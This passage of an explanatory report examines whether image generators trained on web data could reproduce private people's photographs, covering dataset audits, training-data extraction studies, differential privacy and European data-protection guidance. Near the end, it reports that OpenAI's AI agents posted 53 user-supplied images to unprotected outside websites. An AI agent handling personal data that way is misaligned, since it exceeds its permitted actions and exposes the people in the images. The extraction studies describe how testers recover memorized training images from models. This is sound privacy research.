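These cases suggest that some private photographs in the dataset have very few copies, but the organization didn't report copy counts. Its numbers also can't be extrapolated to the full dataset. It says it reviewed less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion entries, and Information Age, an Australian technology publication, puts the Australian sample at 5,850 links. If that sample were random, the full dataset would hold about 190 million photographs of Australian children, several times the population of Australia. The reviewers must have searched where such pictures were likely to be.

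The CommonPool audit used random samples, so it gives a better idea of scale. Amazon's face detector found at least one face in about 19,000 of 100,000 images. At that rate, all 12.8 billion entries would include about 2.4 billion images with faces, or around 2.1 billion if the detector's 86% precision in an earlier test also applies here.

CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default, but users can turn the blurring off. The auditors manually confirmed 854 images in which the program had missed every human face, and estimated that the full dataset contains 100 to 119 million such images. That estimate, which is often the headline number, covers only faces that the blurring missed, most of which were smaller than about 20 by 20 pixels.

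The audit did not separate private individuals from public figures. The entries it found with celebrity names make up 0.9% of its sample, and they would account for less than 5% of the images with faces even if every such entry showed a face. The other images with faces include unnamed celebrities, minor public figures and paid models, and probably a very large number of private people.

The auditors found a name in the caption or the picture for only 52 of the 854 images with confirmed faces, or 6%. The share may differ for larger faces that the program did blur. If 6% is typical, a name would be of little use as a prompt for most private photographs, however many copies the dataset holds.

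The closest thing to a copy count for private pictures comes from a study of pregnancy ultrasounds. In *Privacy in Image Datasets*, Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to find ultrasounds in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million pictures, and it flagged 1,364. They removed 319 duplicates using a copy-detection score, then checked the remaining 1,045 by hand, which left 833 unique ultrasound images.

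The paper counts all 531 removed images as duplicates, which would be 39% of the total. Counting only those removed by the automatic step gives 23%. At 23%, the average ultrasound picture had 1.3 copies, and at least 69% of the pictures occurred once. At 39%, the average was 1.6 copies, and at least 36% occurred once. Both averages are close to the average for LAION-2B as a whole.

Families' own scans may repeat less often than this, because many of the pictures were stock photographs, picture frames for sale or baby shower invitations, which several shops might display. Lohanimit and colleagues' software found 387 names before they removed duplicate pictures and 228 afterwards, so pictures with names also repeated. However, some of those names could be samples printed on invitation designs, and only 62% of the names the software flagged in a test were correct.

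None of these audits reports testing whether a model returned the photographs. Human Rights Watch argued that models trained on LAION-5B can produce identical copies of their training material, including photographs of real people. LAION, the nonprofit that manages the dataset, confirmed that it contained the children's photographs but disputed that models could reproduce personal data verbatim. LAION's denial is too broad, since Stable Diffusion has returned near-copies of real people's portraits. But those portraits were repeated many times in the training data, so they don't show that a model can return a child's picture from a little-read blog.

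LAION removed the identified photographs from a later version of the dataset, which does not affect older models.

### Private people whose pictures spread widely

A web dataset can hold many copies of a private person's photograph even if the person never becomes famous. An awkward school portrait or a photograph of someone's expression at a football match may become a joke that thousands of strangers repost. Most of them will never learn the person's name, and many will add their own text to the picture.

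Many US police agencies publish arrest photographs, and commercial websites republish them, usually with the person's full name. These copies are more likely than copies of viral pictures to pair one face with one name, even if prosecutors later drop the charges. No audit appears to have counted either kind of image in a training set. Some victims' images also circulate against their will, and each further copy is itself a harm to them.

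Deduplication helps all these people much more than it helps someone whose photograph appeared once. Suppose 500 copies of a private person's picture are in LAION-2B, making up 1 in 4 million entries. If deduplication leaves one copy among 1.3 billion different pictures, the picture's share falls by a factor of 325. The share of a photograph that appeared once rises from 1 in 2 billion to 1 in 1.3 billion, so training for the same number of steps would use it about 1.5 times as often. The increase is small and starts from a very low level, but deduplication does not directly protect the person in that photograph.

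How much deduplication helps depends on how many altered copies the method recognizes. If 350 of the 500 copies are byte-identical and the other 150 all have different text or crops, removing exact duplicates would still leave 151 copies. Deduplicating a viral picture therefore requires a method that compares the images themselves. Even the best method normally keeps one copy, so someone who wants their picture out of the dataset still has to ask for its removal.

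Repeated pictures also weaken another protection. Differential privacy is a way of training a model with added noise so that removing any one record barely changes the result. Lohanimit and colleagues point out that duplicates undermine the assumption that one person's picture is one record. In the standard form, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. For $k$ copies of the same photograph, the limit becomes

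$$e^{k\varepsilon}$$

Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon=1$, including a photograph in the training data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 2.7 if the dataset holds one copy, but about 22,000 if it holds ten. Removing duplicates before training would restore the stronger guarantee for people whose photographs had been copied across the web.

### Looking for a documented case

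A limited search of research papers and the web, excluding news archives, found no documented case of a web-trained generator producing a near-copy of a private individual's rarely posted photograph.

The closest examples to private individuals are the catalogue models whose pictures Yarkoni and colleagues obtained with prompts for T-shirts and dresses. These people may have no public role, but shops had reused their photographs many times. Evidence from newer commercial generators more often involves famous people. Bohacek and Farid used ten images that Midjourney v6 had apparently memorized, and many showed recognizable celebrities.

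Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022) describes how an artist called Lapine found pictures in LAION-5B that her doctor had taken in 2013. She found them by uploading a recent photograph of herself to a website that searches the dataset. No generator had produced the pictures, so the case is not an example of copying by a model.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that models never reproduce a private person's photograph. Most extraction studies began with pictures that were repeated many times in the training data. A user who received a near-copy of a stranger's holiday photograph would probably take it for an invented scene. If the photograph was as hard to find online as many of those in the Human Rights Watch reports, a reverse image search would probably not reveal the source either.

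## Estimating the risk for a rarely posted photograph

No published test measures how often a web-trained generator returns a private person's rarely posted photograph, so any estimate has to start from tests on other pictures. The table below compares the closest ones. One of them, described in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), used a small generator trained on 4,096 CelebA portraits. The generator produced no copies among 10,000 pictures at one point in training and an isolated copy at a later point.

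| Test | Subject | Copies of each picture | Training set | What the tester used | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Minor public figure | Not published | 160 million | Her name | A near-copy |
| Most duplicated images, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Recognizable people in 58% of those recovered | 100 or more for most of those recovered | 160 million | Captions | 107 of 350,000 |
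| Most duplicated images, Imagen | Not published | Highest in the set | Smaller than Stable Diffusion's | Captions | 23 of 1,000 |
| Catalogue photographs, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Products and paid models | One photograph reused with many designs | 160 million | Product phrases | Template copies from 43 of 108 phrases |
| Outliers, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Not described | Few or none beyond the original | 160 million | Captions | 0 of 10,000 |
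| Outliers, Imagen | Not published | One, for those recovered | Smaller than Stable Diffusion's | Captions | 3 of 500 |
| Images planted by López Amado and colleagues | Objects and digits | 1 to 4 | 11,512 | No prompt | At most 0.25 near-copies per image in 100,000 pictures |
| CelebA portraits | Celebrities | Normally one | 4,096 | No prompt | An isolated copy in 10,000 pictures |
| DreamBooth models tested by Wu and colleagues | Objects and pets | Shown about 200 times | 4 to 6 photographs | The fine-tuned model and the original | 25% of the photographs |
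| Rarely posted photograph | Private individual | One or a few | Hundreds of millions or more | No published test | No documented case |

### What the published rates can support

The rate is known most precisely for heavily duplicated pictures. Nasr and colleagues recovered 107 images from 350,000 captions, about 1 image per 3,300 captions. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 2,700.

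Their search for outliers in Stable Diffusion recovered none, but zero successes in 10,000 attempts don't prove that the rate is zero. The highest rate $q$ that would still give this result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-q)^{10{,}000}=0.05,\qquad q\approx 0.0003$$

The search of 10,000 outliers found none that the model reproduced, so the 95% upper limit on the rate for outliers is 0.03%, or 300 images per million. This is almost the same as the rate for the most duplicated pictures. If the model reproduced outliers as often as those pictures, a search of 10,000 would still find none about 5% of the time. The search is therefore only modest evidence that images with few copies are safer, and it doesn't show how much safer they are.

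Imagen's result of 3 in 500 is a rate of 0.6%, with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 1.7%. If applied to private portraits, the two outlier results would be consistent with any risk from zero to about 17,000 per million.

Neither result came from a random sample of private faces. The outlier searches excluded most ordinary headshots, and the search of duplicated pictures favoured widely reposted ones. CelebA consists of faces, but its generators were trained on each portrait far more often than a web-scale generator would be.

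The age of the models adds uncertainty. Nasr and colleagues found that their membership inference attack worked much better as their CIFAR-10 models improved. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it identified 7% of the training images for the model that produced the worst pictures and nearly all of them for the model that produced the best. They concluded that future generators might be less private. Since then, many developers have deduplicated their training data, which reduces copying. Nobody has measured the combined effect of better models and deduplication on private portraits.

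### Near-copies that the detection rule misses

A search can count only the copies its method detects. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) describes existing extraction methods as searches for prompts that lead to repeatable pictures. In the 2023 search, a near-copy had to appear at least 10 times among 500 pictures from the same caption to be counted.

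Suppose each generated picture has a chance $p$ of being a near-copy of one particular photograph. As in Chen and colleagues' search of CelebA models, the chance of at least one near-copy in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, use this formula to work out how many attempts someone would need to obtain a memorized passage from a language model. For the 2023 search, the chance of reaching the threshold of 10 is

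$$\sum_{j=10}^{500}\binom{500}{j}\,p^{\,j}\,(1-p)^{500-j}$$

The two chances differ enormously for photographs that come back rarely:

| How often the photograph comes back | At least once in 500 | At least 10 times in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | About 1 in 6 billion |
| 1 in 200 | 92% | About 1 in 3,800 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 3% |
| 1 in 50 | Over 99.9% | 54% |

If Stable Diffusion returned each of the 10,000 outliers once per 1,000 pictures, the search would have generated about 5,000 near-copies, but the rule would almost certainly have flagged none of them. The limit of 300 per million therefore applies only to images that the model returns at least roughly once in 50 pictures.

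The Imagen search may have been a little more sensitive, because Nasr and colleagues compared each picture Imagen generated with the training image for its caption, which could reveal even a single copy. However, they attribute their count to the step that looks for groups of matching pictures.

The rule suits someone who doesn't have the original photograph. A single near-copy of a stranger's portrait looks like any other portrait, and only repetition makes it suspicious. The person in the photograph, or anyone else who has it, can compare it with every output, so they need only one match. If they find none in 500 pictures, the 95% upper limit on the match rate for that photograph and prompt is 0.6%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence level, they would need about 3,000 pictures without a match.

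### Memorized photographs that nobody could obtain

Cooper and colleagues separate memorization from extraction that someone could carry out in practice. They call a passage extractably memorized only if the model generates it with a higher probability than comparable text that was not in the training data, and if someone is almost certain to obtain it within a realistic number of attempts.

Their results for *The Da Vinci Code* show that a model can memorize much more of a book than can practically be extracted. By their comparison, Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of the book. Only 12.3% of the book has at least a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the rest is so unlikely to appear that extracting it would take longer than the age of the universe.

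If a tester had the same 100,000 attempts, an image generator would need to reproduce a photograph about once in 33,000 pictures to meet the 95% standard. The 2023 rule had an even chance of detecting a photograph only if the generator reproduced it about once in 50 pictures. A persistent tester could therefore find a photograph that the published searches missed if its rate fell between those two.

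Such low rates are easier to study in language models, because a researcher can calculate the exact probability of a passage without waiting for the model to produce it. For the image generators in the table, researchers counted copies among generated pictures. A better search method could also make a rare photograph easier to obtain, as it did when Chen and colleagues steered CelebA models towards clusters of similar faces.

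A very rare match may also be a coincidence. Among 100,000 generated headshots, one might closely resemble a photograph that the model never trained on. Cooper and colleagues show the same problem with short passages from Wikipedia. A language model correctly completed 7.54% of ten-token passages from its training data, but also 1.84% of newer passages, so about a quarter of the apparent copying could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token passages, coincidental matches almost disappeared. A detailed full-size photograph is probably more like the longer passage, but a tightly cropped portrait against a plain background is more likely to match by chance.

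### Average risk, highest risk and a known caption

The average risk can be low even when a few people face a high one. Suppose a training set contains a million private photographs. Ten of them each have a 50% chance of coming back in a search, and the others never do. The average risk is then 5 per million.

López Amado and colleagues' experiments with planted images suggest which photographs might be in the exposed group. Doubling an image's distance from the other training images multiplied its critical scale, their measure of storage, by 4.25, while doubling its number of copies multiplied it by 1.49. By that estimate, doubling the distance had about the same effect as making twelve times as many copies. An unusual photograph that appeared once could therefore be stored more strongly than an ordinary one with several copies, though storage alone doesn't make a model likely to reproduce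 it in normal use.

The risk also depends on what the tester types. Over all possible prompts $c$, the chance that one generated picture is a near-copy of photograph $i$ is

$$P_i=\sum_c P(c)\,p_i(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the chance that someone enters prompt $c$ and $p_i(c)$ is the chance that the model then returns the photograph. Suppose one prompt in 10 million is close enough to the original caption to work, and the model then returns the photograph once in 1,000 pictures. An ordinary user's chance of receiving it is 1 in 10 billion per picture. Someone who knows the caption has a chance of 1 in 1,000.

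The searches of duplicated images and outliers used the original captions, so their rates describe the second situation. A stranger could hardly guess the caption that gave two Australian boys' full names, ages and preschool, but a relative, a neighbour or an estranged parent could come close. Many other photographs have no name in their captions, so even an acquaintance would have little basis for guessing them.

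### What a direct measurement would require

Researchers could estimate the average risk by drawing a random sample of private people's photographs from a public training set and generating many images from each caption. They would compare every image with the original photograph instead of waiting for ten matching images. To show with 95% confidence that the model reproduces fewer than one photograph in a million, they would need to test about 3 million photographs and find no copies. At 500 images per photograph, they would have to generate 1.5 billion images, almost nine times as many as in the 2023 search.

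They would also need a control group of similar photographs that the generator had not seen, such as later pictures by the same photographers. In Cooper and colleagues' test, a photograph counts as memorized only if it scores higher than a threshold set by the controls. With $N$ controls, the lowest false alarm rate the test can guarantee is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

With a thousand controls, the researchers could set a false alarm rate of about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 3 million photographs could produce 3,000 false alarms, far more than the handful of real copies they were looking for. They would need millions of controls or have to inspect the matches by hand.

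This study would be expensive but possible for an open model with known training data. It would also require researchers to collect private people's photographs on a large scale, which is itself a privacy problem. If ten photographs in a million each had a 50% chance of being reproduced, a sample of 3 million would contain about 30 of them, and the study would probably recover about 15. But researchers wouldn't know which people outside the sample were equally exposed.

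### The "insignificant" likelihood test in European law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the legal question is whether a finished model still contains personal data. The Irish regulator put this question to the European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on how to apply the law. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the Board concluded that regulators can't assume every model trained on personal data is anonymous and have to decide case by case.

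A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone could extract personal data about them from the model itself, including by methods that work only some of the time, and that someone could obtain it by using the model, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time, available technology and any extra information they could get.

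The opinion sets no numerical limit, but it requires the likelihood to be insignificant for "any data subject", meaning any person whose data is involved, so a low average is not enough. On a plain reading, Stable Diffusion 1.4 would probably fail because of Ann Graham Lotz alone, since typing her name was enough to recover her portrait. The model could fail even if every private individual in its training data were safe.

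A model that fails the test can be legal, but the GDPR still applies to it, so whoever uses it needs a legal basis and must respect people's rights. The EDPB also expects regulators to treat a public model differently from one that only a company's employees can use. An unknown number of people can attack a public model with methods the developer never considered.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted for public consultation in July 2026, confirm that the likelihood of identification doesn't have to be zero, only insignificant in reality. They also accept that data can be anonymous for one organization and personal for another that has more information. This could matter a great deal for a photograph in an image generator, because a former partner would immediately recognize a face that a stranger might not know. The draft lists partners, friends, colleagues and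 neighbours among the people whose knowledge may count.

Parts of the EDPB's draft make a small risk harder to dismiss. The EDPB warns against relying on people's lack of motivation to identify someone, which is hard to prove and can change. Identification can also happen by accident, and it usually becomes easier as technology improves, so the EDPB says organizations should repeat their assessments. It treats a dataset as anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. The same reasoning fits the opinion's focus on every individual, although a generator's weights are not a dataset in the usual sense.

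One check in the draft resembles the experiments that removed a portrait from a training set. An organization can produce its supposedly anonymous data twice, with and without one person's record. If someone can draw a conclusion about that person only from the version with the record, the conclusion depends on the person's own data. For a large generator, this check would require training a second model at a cost of millions of dollars, so few developers could do it for even one person.

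The other draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), covers the collection of training data and was open for comments until October 30, 2026. The EDPB (2026) lists precautions developers can take, including excluding some sources, deleting or anonymizing personal data early, and limiting memorization and regurgitation (a model repeating its training data). These precautions can help a developer argue that its interest in scraping outweighs the effect on the people concerned.

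The test leaves regulators a lot of discretion. Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of EDRi, a European digital rights network, warned that national authorities might enforce it inconsistently (Euronews, 2024). That seems likely for image generators. One authority could accept a search that found no copies among 10,000 images, while another could object that the search would have missed a photograph the model reproduced once per 1,000 images.

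### Arguments about a very small risk

There is a good case that the risk for a typical private person is negligible. One photograph is a tiny part of the training data, most users would never type its caption, and even the right caption might require thousands of attempts. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) makes a similar argument about copyright, that users probably won't make 1,000 attempts to extract a work they can find elsewhere.

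They also cite a 2025 judgment in a case brought by Getty Images, in which the English High Court found that the Stable Diffusion model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. A passage they quote from the judgment describes a single training image's effect on the model as limited. A Munich court reached the opposite conclusion that year about song lyrics in ChatGPT, but its decision is under appeal. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that, under US law, a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can easily get the work out of it.

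These arguments apply only partly to private photographs. Lemley and Cooper assume that users can find the work elsewhere, but Human Rights Watch described children's photographs that seemed impossible to find through an online search. If a generator could reproduce one of those photographs, the generator might be the easiest way for a stranger to see it. A stalker could also have a reason to try thousands of times. The limited effect of a typical training image is also an average, so it is weak evidence about an exceptional image.

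The main counterargument is scale. If a fifth of Stable Diffusion's 160 million training images show faces, as in CommonPool, it was trained on about 30 million images of faces. At the upper limit for outliers, 0.03%, the model would reproduce about 9,000 of them often enough for the 2023 rule to have a fair chance of detecting them. At one per million, the number would be 30, and at one per billion, probably zero. The evidence is consistent with all three rates.

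The risk also depends on how many pictures are generated. If a service made 100 million pictures a day and one in a billion were a near-copy of a private photograph, it would produce such a copy about every ten days. Most recipients would never know it was a copy, which limits the harm but also means that few would report it.

A developer can't easily correct such a failure afterwards. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary on the draft web scraping guidelines, notes that the EDPB acknowledges how hard it is to make a model unlearn something. With an open model, people also keep the copies they have downloaded.

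The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone who has posted one holiday photograph has little reason to worry that an image generator will show it to strangers, although no study supports a specific probability. A developer who claims that its model contains nobody's personal data needs much stronger evidence than any published search provides.

### Harm that requires no memorization

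A private person probably faces much more risk from someone uploading their photograph to a generator than from a model memorizing it.

Meta's Muse Image, which drew complaints in July 2026, let users tag a public Instagram account and ask for realistic pictures of its owner without uploading a photograph. Digital Camera World's *Instagram’s controversial AI won’t just copy your face* reported that the feature seemed to be on by default for adults with public profiles. The magazine's writer tried three accounts, including her own, before finding one whose settings allowed it. The result looked quite like the account's owner, who was not notified. Owners could opt out by turning off a setting under "Sharing and reuse."

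This produces a likeness rather than a near-copy, and it works on the first attempt. The user needs only an account name, which is far easier to find than the caption of an old photograph. A person with a public account and a few clear portraits could be exposed even if no web dataset contains their pictures.

Photographs that people give to an AI company can also leak without passing through a model's weights. In September 2026, RBC-Ukraine reported, citing OpenAI, that OpenAI's AI agents had posted 53 user-supplied images from its training data to outside websites. The links were unlisted but unprotected, so other people could still find them. OpenAI called this use of personal information improper and was working with the hosting companies to remove the images, some of which were still online.

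These were the users' own files, not generated pictures that had to be compared with an original. OpenAI could not warn the people affected because technical and legal limits prevented it from linking the pictures to accounts. RBC-Ukraine also reported that OpenAI used ordinary users' conversations for training by default. The company could still train on a conversation after a user opted out if the user rated a response in it.
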